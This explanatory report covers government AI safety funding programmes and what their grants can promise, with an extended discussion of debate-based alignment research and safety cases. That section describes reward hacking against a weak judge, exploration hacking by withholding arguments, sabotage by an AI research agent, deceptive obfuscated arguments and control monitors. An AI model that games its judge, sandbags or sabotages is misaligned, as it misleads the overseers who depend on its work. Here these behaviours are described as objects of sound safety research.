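# What Government AI Safety Research Funds Promise to Deliver

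## Public AI safety funds and the things they can promise

Public AI safety funds are government programmes that pay researchers to work on making advanced AI systems safe. Most date from 2023 or later. The hardest problem they cover is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than the people checking it. The funds also pay for related work, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities or proving that software meets its specification.

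### Why governments fund alignment research

The difficulty comes from how developers build modern AI models. They train a model on examples instead of writing its rules, then adjust it to give more of the answers that human raters, or models standing in for them, score highly. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When a model writes a long proof or rewrites a large program, few raters can check all of it, and training may then favour work that merely looks right. Researchers also worry that a model could pursue a goal its developers did not intend and behave well only while people are watching.

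The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and funds research on its risks, considers today's training and control methods "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". It cites early signs from small-scale experiments that advanced AI could act unpredictably or undermine its developers' objectives.

Governments introduced funding for AI safety in stages. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, opened a call on "learning-enabled systems", meaning any system with a machine-learning component, from medical software to autonomous machines. The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes failures that include a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is the alignment problem. That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States announced safety institutes.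 The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that their work included testing models that developers submitted voluntarily. In May 2024 leaders meeting in Seoul agreed to build a network of such institutes. CTV News' *Federal government launching research institute for AI safety* connects these moves with expert warnings that AI could pose an existential risk. Canada launched its own institute in November 2024, and in July 2025 Britain launched the Alignment Project, a fund specifically for alignment.

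British officials gave two different reasons for that fund. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment urgent and "under-resourced" and warned that misaligned, highly capable systems could act in ways beyond human control. The government also argued that lack of trust holds back the adoption of AI, so solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to it. A fund could partly meet this commercial aim by making today's products more reliable. Addressing Irving's concern requires results that hold for systems nobody has built yet, and those are much harder to promise by a set date.

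The field was small enough for modest public sums to matter. Open Philanthropy, its largest philanthropic funder, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is also Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project opened with £15 million, or about $20 million.

Several kinds of public body fund AI safety research. A grant fund invites proposals and picks among them, as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) does. A research agency sets a technical goal and pays outside teams to pursue it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the much older US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) both work this way. A safety institute tests advanced AI systems and does or funds research on their risks. These categories can overlap. The Alignment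 Project is a grant fund, but a safety institute runs it, and its backers include ARIA, the Canadian and Australian institutes, and the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

### Deliverables, milestones, outputs and outcomes

Funders describe what they expect using a few terms that sound interchangeable but have different meanings. To see the differences, suppose a university team wins £500,000 over two years to study debate, a method for supervising AI in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges the argument. The team wants to know whether judges with no training in biology can pick the right answer to hard biology questions after reading a debate.

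A **deliverable** is something the team promises to hand over. Here that might be a set of 1,000 biology questions with verified answers, the software that runs the debates, a paper and a final report. Some funders use the word more narrowly. In Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, a deliverable is a report that lets the Commission or its agency monitor the project, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's annotated copy of the application form, *Standard Application Form (HE RIA, IA)* (2025). A long list of deliverables on a Horizon Europe project may therefore include a lot of paperwork, such as data management plans.

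A **milestone** is a dated, checkable stage of the work, and a funder may tie payment or continuation to it. The debate team could promise to finish a pilot with 50 judges by month eight and then decide, with the funder, whether the main experiment is worth running. "Improve our understanding of debate by month eight" would not be a milestone, because nobody could check whether it had happened. The Horizon Europe form also requires that the achievement of a milestone be verifiable.

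An **output** is anything the project produces, whether or not the team promised it. If a doctoral student notices that a widely used test of AI models contains wrong answers and publishes corrections, the corrections are an output but not a deliverable. The Horizon Europe form lists trained researchers and new networks, as well as algorithms and datasets, among the things a project may generate. An alignment programme can therefore truthfully report a long list of results when it has mostly produced people who now work in the field, which may be worth paying for but is not the same as producing a working method.

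An **outcome** is the change in the world that the output was meant to bring about. For the debate project, it might be that an AI company starts using debate to check its models' work and catches errors it would otherwise have missed. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency's copy of the form gives an airport example. A project tries out a passenger-flow forecasting system at three airports, which is a result. Nine European airports then adopt the system, which is an outcome. The form also has a category, impacts, for wider and slower effects. In the example, each airport can handle 15% more passengers at its peak and spends less on expansion.

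Now suppose the debate experiment fails, and judges do no better after reading a debate than after reading a single AI answer. The team can still have met every milestone and handed over every deliverable. Its paper is a good output and may save other groups two years of work, but no company adopts the method. Even a successful method might go unused, because adoption depends on a company that never signed the grant agreement. A research team can therefore promise outputs in good faith, but neither the team nor its funder can promise outcomes.

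### Grants, contracts and in-house research

How much a researcher has to promise also depends on how the government buys the research.

A **grant** pays for work that a researcher has proposed. In return, the researcher must carry out the plan, spend the money only on that work and report on progress. The National Science Foundation (NSF) requires the lead researcher on a multi-year grant to report every year. Within 120 days of the grant's end, the researcher must also submit a final report and a plain summary for the public, and the NSF posts the summary unedited. If a report is missing, the NSF delays further instalments and pending applications from any lead researcher on the award. A report that the idea did not work meets the requirement.

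British terms can be tougher. The UK government's *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* (2025) is a template that departments fill in for their own schemes. It requires the department to review each grant every year against "agreed outcomes, milestones and indicative performance measures" in an annex. A recipient that cannot show progress the department considers satisfactory is in default, and the department may suspend payment, cut the grant, demand money back or end the agreement. If the recipient could still fix the problem, the department must give it a chance to do so before it demands money back or terminates for default. The department can also end a grant when nobody is at fault, with a suggested notice period of three months.

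Under terms like these, whether a failed experiment counts as a default depends on what the parties wrote in the annex. If the debate team promised to test 200 judges by month 18, it can report a negative result without financial penalty. If it promised to raise the judges' accuracy by ten percentage points, it took on a financial risk that depends on an open scientific question. Sensible applicants will promise the test, and funders who want people to try difficult ideas have reason to accept that. This probably explains why formal promises in this field tend to sound much more modest than the announcements around them.

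The timing of payment can also affect who is able to apply. The UK AI Security Institute's smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, offers grants of up to £200,000. According to the institute's *Grants*, the fund pays monthly in arrears, after the team has done and reported the work, and requires reports based on milestones. On those terms, the invented debate project would have to cover nearly £21,000 each month before being reimbursed, if it spent evenly. A large university could easily do this, but a three-person non-profit might not be able to apply. The fund will consider a single advance payment in exceptional cases.

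A **contract** buys a product or service that the government has specified. In May 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) announced the award of a contract to deliver the next International AI Safety Report, which included recruiting the experts. The EU's AI Office, which helps to enforce the bloc's AI law, also buys safety work by contract. Its contractors are to run workshops on risk and produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, according to the copy of the tender in AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They are also to build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Keeping a test secret may prevent developers from training their models to pass it, but it also makes the quality of the work hard for outsiders to judge.

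If a contractor fails to supply the specified item, the buyer can ordinarily withhold payment and, depending on the terms, end the contract or claim damages. These remedies are stronger than those under most grants, but they only cover things the buyer can describe in advance. A government could order the debate software, or a trial with 200 judges and a report by a certain date. It could not sensibly order proof that debate works, because an honest supplier would turn the job down and a less honest one would have a strong incentive to design an easy trial.

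With **in-house research**, the government employs the researchers itself and publishes an agenda of what they intend to study. When the Australian Government (2025) announced its AI Safety Institute, it said the work would include technical assessments and published research. If these disappoint, there is no grant to recover, so the remedies are political. A minister can change the institute's leadership or budget, and legislators can ask critical questions. AAP's *AI on a budget* describes how the Australian senator David Pocock pressed the industry minister on why the institute would have so much less money than its British and Canadian counterparts.

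In-house teams can change course quickly. If the debate pilot failed, staff at an institute could drop the idea the following week, and outsiders might never learn that they had tried it. Institutes also depend on companies for access to the most advanced models. At Bletchley, eight major developers agreed to let the British institute test their models before launch, but The Logic reported in 2024 that the institute had since had trouble getting access. An institute therefore can't guarantee such tests, even if they are on its agenda.

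Real programmes mix these arrangements. Canada's institute has one stream of research led by outside investigators, which it funds through an agreement with the research organisation CIFAR, and another of government-directed projects at the National Research Council. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* describes the agreement for the council's projects as a memorandum of understanding, which is made between public bodies. The legal form does not always show how open-ended the research is. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) is a contract notice, a type of document governments also use to buy ordinary goods, but it called for work on theory.

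### The programmes at a glance

The budgets in the table cover different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking the funds. The Alignment Project's total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The NSF programme also drew partly on philanthropic money. The Canadian and Australian budgets pay for whole institutes, which do more than research.

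Most figures come from the funders: the NSF's call, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) and the Australian Government's *National AI Plan*. AAP reports that the Australian money covers four years. For the EU tender, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives €9.08 million, while the copy of the July 2025 notice in licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives €9.33 million. The figure for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, originally the US AI Safety Institute, is the least certain because it comes from a secondary source, Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*. The table omits DARPA and Horizon Europe because each funds many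 separate projects, most of them on other subjects.

| Programme | Country | Start | Budget | Type of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (National Science Foundation) | United States | February 2023 | $20 million planned over two years | Grants |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | United States | November 2023 | $10 million initially | In-house research |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | United Kingdom | April 2024 | £59 million over four years | Research agency funding for outside teams |
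| Canadian AI Safety Institute (Government of Canada) | Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research funding through CIFAR, plus government projects |
| The Alignment Project (UK AI Security Institute) | United Kingdom | July 2025 | Over £27 million in the first round | Grants |
| AI Office technical assistance for AI safety | European Union | July 2025 | About €9 million | Contracts |
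| Australian AI Safety Institute (Australian Government) | Australia | Early 2026 | A$29.9 million over four years | In-house research |

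## What progress on alignment would have to show

One way to judge the research a programme has funded is by how close each result has come to affecting a decision about a real system. This section rates that on a four-level scale.

| Level | Result | Evidence that would place work there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A published finding | A public paper, proof or dataset that others can check |
| 2 | A method tested on realistic models | An experiment on a model similar to those in use, on tasks the model can fail, with ordinary training for comparison |
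| 3 | A method adopted by a developer of frontier models | The developer's own statement that it uses the method on a named model |
| 4 | A completed safety case that relies on the method | A full argument that a named system is safe enough for a named use, on which the developer based its decision to go ahead |

The levels measure how close research is to being used, not its scientific merit. A proof that a popular method cannot work would be at level one, but it might still be the most useful result a fund pays for.

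Level two requires more than a demonstration on a toy problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions, and its verdicts served as the reward. Under ordinary training, the stronger model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which researchers call reward hacking. The team then had the same model also criticize each solution before the judge ruled. Peak accuracy on unseen problems rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the real answers. The gain is small. It matters more that accuracy also held up as training continued, because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

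In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The team had to cap critiques at 150 words, which also stopped the critic from making more detailed points that might have helped the judge. I would put this work at level two for mathematics and no higher than level one for anything else.

Evidence for level three is scarce. Debate belongs to a family of methods called scalable oversight, which are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say they know of no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production. Developers keep much of their training secret, so some may be using them without saying so. Geoffrey Irving, who has left the UK AI Security Institute,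 told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that the big developers' plans all include some version of scalable oversight, with models helping to supervise themselves. A developer might choose a method because it is cheap, so even open adoption would not prove that the method works.

At level four, the safety case has to help make the system safer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) contrasts alignment safety cases with those in older safety-critical industries, where engineers use the safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. AI researchers have mostly proposed arguments that a developer would assemble after building the system. A safety case written the week before launch, when nobody is willing to change the design, would be weak evidence.

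Only the first two levels are within a university team's own power.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a possible level-four argument. All four authors, including Irving, were then at the UK AI Security Institute. They call it a sketch because many of the research results it needs do not exist yet, so it also serves as a list of research a funder might pay for.

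The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is sabotage, for example a paper with false results. Developers send the agent a question in a sealed datacentre and let it work for perhaps 12 hours, on a job that would take people one or two weeks. They take out something like a research paper and reset the datacentre. Before any of this, they train the agent through debate. The argument that this is safe needs four claims:

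1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game implies honesty, which here means giving correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent stays honest once it is in use.
4. The use can tolerate the errors that remain.

To show that the agent is good at the game, a developer has to establish that training reached an equilibrium, a point where neither debater could do better by changing strategy. Scores that have stopped rising are some evidence of this, but they could also level off because a model is deliberately holding back a strong argument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score barely drops, it probably was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several such checks, but they do not know how to get a robust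 guarantee and call this a major gap.

The link from skill to honesty is harder to test because people can't tell which answers are correct. The sketch addresses this with a hypothetical exhaustive debate, in which the debaters explore every argument and counterargument and a judge rules on every branch. The developer would need to prove that a real, short debate reaches the same result, and then provide evidence that the exhaustive debate would reach the correct answer.

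Obfuscated arguments threaten the proof. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes found the problem at OpenAI, in experiments where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that was false somewhere, though neither side knew where. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong. The dishonest one could reply that an able opponent would have pointed to the flaw if there were one.

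Whether the exhaustive debate would reach the right answer depends largely on the judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over training, but a bias that all judges share would remain. Trial debates on questions with known answers could measure such biases, at least in subjects like mathematics. The sketch also uses an AI model that imitates human judges, so the developer has to show that the imitation is accurate.

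Keeping the agent honest in use is, in theory, the simplest part. Every answer goes to a debate, and the developer keeps retraining the agent on the results. The developer mostly needs to show that it has set this up properly and retrains often enough. This approach fails if the agent can do serious harm before the next update.

Finally, the deployment has to tolerate some errors. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and gets one in 1,000 wrong, the developer should expect about ten bad actions. The sketch assumes the worst, that all ten belong to a deliberate plan, so the developer must show that successful sabotage would take many more than ten. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop a plan from continuing across runs, and the finished paper must also survive repeated debates about whether it is true. A paper that misleads without containing a false statement might still pass.

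Buhl and colleagues also put this as a formula. Let *h* be the most harm one decision can do, *k* the delay before retraining, *T* the number of decisions and *ε* the error rate left after debate training. Up to a constant, total harm is at most *hk√T* + *hεT*. As *T* grows, *hk√T* becomes small compared with *T*, but *hεT* grows in proportion to it. Frequent retraining therefore can't make up for a high error rate.

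The paper itself calls the argument "not strong with current techniques". It also expresses doubt that the most dangerous systems would ever be used where a few errors are harmless, and hope that an early, closely confined system could do safety research that helps with later ones.

### The "Sensitive Debate" protocol

Theorists have since made progress on proving that a short debate can substitute for an exhaustive one. The 2025 sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, a protocol that was unpublished at the time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a simpler protocol that has stronger guarantees.

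Suppose an AI system called Alice has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees beforehand to accept the claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. A second system, Bob, looks for errors. Each round goes like this:

1. Alice splits the disputed claim into smaller claims, here one per published paper, and states whether each is true. If these answers do not add up to the original claim under the agreed rule, Alice loses.
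2. Bob calculates how easily mistakes in the answers could overturn the conclusion. If the result is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the next round is about that claim.

After a fixed number of rounds, a person checks the one remaining claim. Alice wins if the stated answer matches the person's judgement, and otherwise Bob wins.

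Suppose Alice reports that two thirds of the papers support the assumption, when at most half do. She has then falsely reported at least one sixth of all the papers as supporting it. If Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds, the chance that Alice's report on it is false is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, which is 1/4. The protocol can deal with obfuscated arguments this way because Bob does not need to know where the lie is.

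A claim that 50 of 99 papers agree is the hard case, because one misreported paper is enough to flip the majority and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol, Alice loses for relying on such a fragile argument. Li and colleagues think this restriction is natural when each piece of evidence depends on fuzzy human judgement.

Fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*, measures an argument's fragility. Each smaller claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of mistakes that would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total across all the claims is *ρ*. It is 4 in the two-thirds example, 50 in the 50-of-99 example, and 99 for an argument with 99 steps that must all hold. Bob picks each claim with probability equal to its weight divided by *ρ*, so when the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of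 picking a false answer.

Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64. About 300 repetitions, each needing one human judgement, would raise it to 99%. If every claim splits into 99 smaller ones, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 judgements.

Prover-estimator debate covers the same class of problems, but it only guarantees honesty on average across many questions, and one debater's winning strategy may depend on the other's in complicated ways. The new protocol guarantees honesty on each question, and honest play is best whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

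They also proved a lower bound. If every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and the final claims are all different, any checker that gets the right answer with probability 1 − *ε* needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> human judgements. In the three-round example, 90% reliability takes at least 52. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole tree. The only way they see to avoid it is to stop treating human judgement as a black box that a protocol can consult but not look inside, and they do not know how to do that.

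This is a published proof, so it counts as level one, and it fills only part of the gap in the safety case. It assumes that the person at the end judges correctly and that an honest Alice can find a sturdy argument for a true claim. Buhl and colleagues had already warned that many questions in AI research might not have such an argument.

A good strategy also doesn't help if training never finds it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that do not know in advance what the judge will accept and have to learn it from verdicts. The paper constructs cases where opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. It also finds cases where a few wrong verdicts cause many more wrong answers. If a learner would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts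 can force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts can fall wherever they do most damage, so they do not rule out that random errors average out, but they do make the quality of the judges more important.

### Human and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both humans and weaker AI models as judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. They recruited 507 people online for five versions of the experiment, choosing them so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

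In the basic version, people picked a statement, read the debate and picked again. The share who picked correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison version, a single AI system argued for one statement, which could be the false one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Pooling several people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate in a group added no benefit.

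The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that may be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, outnumbered judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one.

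The human result is encouraging but modest. Guessing would score 50%, and people started below that partly because the team had recruited so many with mistaken beliefs. The questions were simple choices between two statements, and no outside expert had checked them. For the safety case, the gap between people and models may matter more than either score, because a developer that trains with an AI imitation of human judges can't assume the imitation will respond to debates as people do.

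### How much confidence is enough

Suppose researchers filled all these gaps for today's models. People in the field would still disagree about how much that showed.

Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research whose founders want reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people. They call the methods of AI companies "essentially reactive", because those methods can work without giving any insight into when they will fail. One of their goals is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level given enough training and data. They hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. They do not expect a proof for real neural networks, and they say all of their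 research bets could fail.

Irving's main reason is that every test so far has involved systems that people can still more or less supervise. He gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind. The team trained it not to make racist statements when answering factual questions, and it mostly complied. When they later taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he does not think anyone should rely on that.

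The rival view is that developers can align models by testing each one, correcting what goes wrong and using the improved model to help with the next. Irving, who opposes this view, attributes an early form of it to Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. By Irving's account of a conversation from around 2018, when both were at OpenAI, Amodei argued that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would stay good as it grew. Kenton and colleagues, who work for a developer, make a more limited case. They call using the previous generation of model to judge the next "a natural way that AGI development could proceed" (AGI is AI that matches people across most tasks). They found that debate needs "some care and iteration" to work, and they got it working by noticing that the critic was long-winded and capping its word count.

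There is also some evidence that AI can do part of the correcting. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures, with a comparison group of 28 people who had each published on the failure they were assigned. Public benchmarks or automated audits can measure all ten, and the researchers did not test whether the fixes survive long further training on other tasks. The results support repeated correction of faults that people already know how to detect.

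*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving also co-wrote, argues that the important faults are errors of judgement. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents produces the evidence that the next is safe. It argues that the plan could fail even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, because much alignment research consists of judgements that have no clear test of success and that people tend to get wrong, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much more capable one.

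Training agents on human approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, produce more work than anyone can review, or use arguments that people can't follow.

Combining the evidence is a separate problem. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Papers written by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing forms of debate do not solve this problem because they do not handle uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

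In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, before finding out that it did not. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment lacks a safe way to find out, because the discovery might come only after a company has deployed a dangerous system. The disagreement is mainly about whether serious failures will show up first in mild forms, while people can still fix them. If they do, repeated correction is a reasonable plan and a level-two result on today's models counts for a lot. The result counts for much less if a model's behaviour changes sharply once people can no longer check its work.

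Resolution still plans to rely heavily on automated research. Its founders argue that theory gives them an extra way to screen the results, since a proof is easier to check than a judgement about an experiment. Someone must also decide which theorems are worth proving, and the founders admit that today's models are worse at this than the best researchers.

Bowkis and colleagues compare people in the later stages of automated research to a funding body assessing the results of a grant. A public funder likewise has to judge work it may not be able to check fully. Some of the tests they propose would fit inside an ordinary grant. A team could give non-experts a research question that specialists can already answer, and measure whether debate or another method brings them closer to the specialists' answer. Another team could give AI agents the notes from a finished project too recent to be in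 their training data, and see whether they reach the same result.

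## The UK Alignment Project: what grant holders had to promise

Of the public programmes, the Alignment Project funds this kind of research most directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened it to applicants on 30 July 2025, offering £50,000 to £1 million per project and occasionally more. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the terms. The invented debate project, at £500,000 over two years, would have been close to the average award, so it is a convenient example of what a team had to promise.

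### The research agenda

AISI wanted work on either of two questions set out in its *Our priority research areas*. One is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when the systems attempt them. Researchers usually call this control. The other is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. In the debate safety case, the sealed datacentre is a control measure, and the debate training is meant to answer the second question.

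Control has moved faster than debate. When AISI began studying it, no developer had any defences, so researchers had to simulate some and attack them. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. By that account, control has reached level three on the four-level scale, a level at which debate has no documented example.

AISI arranged the agenda by discipline so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could go straight to the problems that needed their skills. The disciplines run roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Some sections are much more detailed than others, which AISI says is mostly because its staff and collaborators had already worked in those areas. Applicants could also propose a problem not on the agenda.

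Three of the winning projects described in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* show how different the products can be.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules and incentives shape behaviour. They will model how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time. They will also study what developers could achieve by choosing what a system remembers and forgets, which is impossible when all the participants are human. AISI expects "a more systematic framework" from this. That goal is too vague to check by a given date, so a useful milestone would have to be narrower, such as a theorem about one way of limiting memory.

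The project led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford is easier to check. It concerns optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a meaningful scale and also test whether changing one part of the transformer, the standard design for language models, speeds up training, which an experiment can settle. The safety question is whether developers could use the extra predictability to steer training towards an aligned solution when a misaligned one is simpler, and a clear result on speed might not answer it.

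LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A third component tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. This work is closer to building a product, so LawZero could reasonably promise a prototype. AISI goes further and says the work "lays essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems", which is a hope about what the research will achieve.

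AISI introduces the agenda without saying what would count as success for the fund as a whole. It sets no target, for example, for developers adopting new methods or for grants solving open problems. Statements from the fund's expert advisers on AISI's website suggest different standards. Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, both theoretical computer scientists, stress provable guarantees. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, says research can "clarify the severity of these risks" as well as reduce them. Strong evidence that alignment is harder than expected would be a success by Shlegeris's standard, but it would not provide the guarantees that Lincoln and Goldwasser want.

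Another adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, says it will take a lot more research "to make these objectives concrete". That is a fair reason not to promise a solution to alignment by a certain year, but a weaker one for having no target at all. AISI researchers had already listed the results missing from a safety case based on debate, and the fund could have aimed to produce two or three of them.

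### From application to final report

Teams first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words to describe the problem, 200 for the budget and 500 for "Deliverables and Timeline". AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists the acceptable deliverables as "research papers, code, simulations, experiments, services, prototypes, or a combination". The debate team could have listed its question set, software and paper well within the word limit. A team that promised only a paper, level one on the scale, would also have met the requirement.

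Applications had to pass all five of AISI's criteria:

1. **Relevance.** The research had to fit the fund's objectives. Debate plainly did.
2. **Feasibility.** The plan needed clear objectives, methods and "expected outcomes", and a realistic timetable and budget.
3. **Innovation.** The work had to go beyond incremental improvements. A larger repeat of an earlier debate experiment might have struggled here, even though the field could use one.
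4. **Actionability.** AISI wanted tangible outputs and an account of how the findings would reach people who could use them. The debate team might have named an AI company, but it did not need that company's agreement.
5. **Capacity.** The team had to show suitable expertise and a track record, and justify the resources it wanted.

Feasibility and innovation pull against each other, which gave applicants another reason to promise an experiment and not its result.

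Research sponsors, who were AISI staff, reviewed the expressions of interest. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks, from 17 September to 15 October, to write a full application with a sponsor's help, though AISI told applicants that the usual time was three weeks. Sponsors advised on scope, methods, risks and costs. This was the best opportunity to turn a vague promise into one that somebody could check. A good sponsor might have asked the debate team how many judges it needed to detect a five-point improvement, or what it would do if the pilot showed no effect.

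A separate panel assessed the finished applications. AISI kept the sponsors off it to avoid "advocacy bias", since people who have spent a month improving a proposal tend to want it to be funded.

Winners usually could not negotiate the funding agreement. AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, and that projects in the fund generally last six to 24 months. The debate team's two years were the recommended maximum, and a grant from AISI alone might have covered little more than the pilot.

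As in its Challenge Fund, AISI paid monthly in arrears against milestone reports. Teams also typically had a monthly call with the sponsor and reported on agreed financial and non-financial measures. If a team could not finish and had no valid reason, AISI could end the funding or ask for part of it back after a formal review. This rule should not have deterred anyone from trying a difficult idea, because a team could complete its project even if the results were disappointing.

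At the end of the grant, the team submitted a report on its findings, deliverables and outcomes. The Alignment Project's staff then checked "whether all agreed outcomes have been met". AISI seems to use "outcomes" loosely, to mean whatever results the parties agreed on. A negative result could therefore pass or fail depending on what the team had promised, as under the government's model agreement. The guidance sets no penalty for failing the final review, and by then the team would already have received most of its money.

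This check has two weaknesses. The staff who ran the fund and worked with the teams also judged the final reports, without the independent panel that AISI used for selection. AISI also did not commit in either document to publishing those reports, so outsiders may have to rely on papers, which researchers have less incentive to write when a project has gone badly. AISI could largely fix this by publishing each team's original deliverables with its final report.

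Grant holders own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. In principle the institute could give the debate software to an AI company without asking the team again. That would remove one obstacle to adoption, but the company would still have to want to use the software.

The fund invited people who were only beginning to explore alignment, but its rules favoured established researchers. Grants could not cover training. Doctoral students could take part but could not lead a project unless their institution employed them. AISI also told career changers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had delivered research in the field. These rules were sensible for a fund whose grants were mostly limited to two years, but they made it better suited to bringing in established researchers from other fields, such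 as economics professors, than to training new alignment researchers.

### AISI's two earlier grant schemes

AISI had already tried much of this procedure on a smaller scale. Its first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, dealt with the effects of AI on society. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* explains that risks depend on both the model and the systems and infrastructure around it. The call, which closed in November 2024, offered seed grants for work on sectors such as healthcare, finance and energy, where AI might come into use within two to five years. One example of a suitable project, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024), was tracking the use and misuse of AI. AISI wanted ideas that would help government act, so a team could deliver something useful without improving any AI model.

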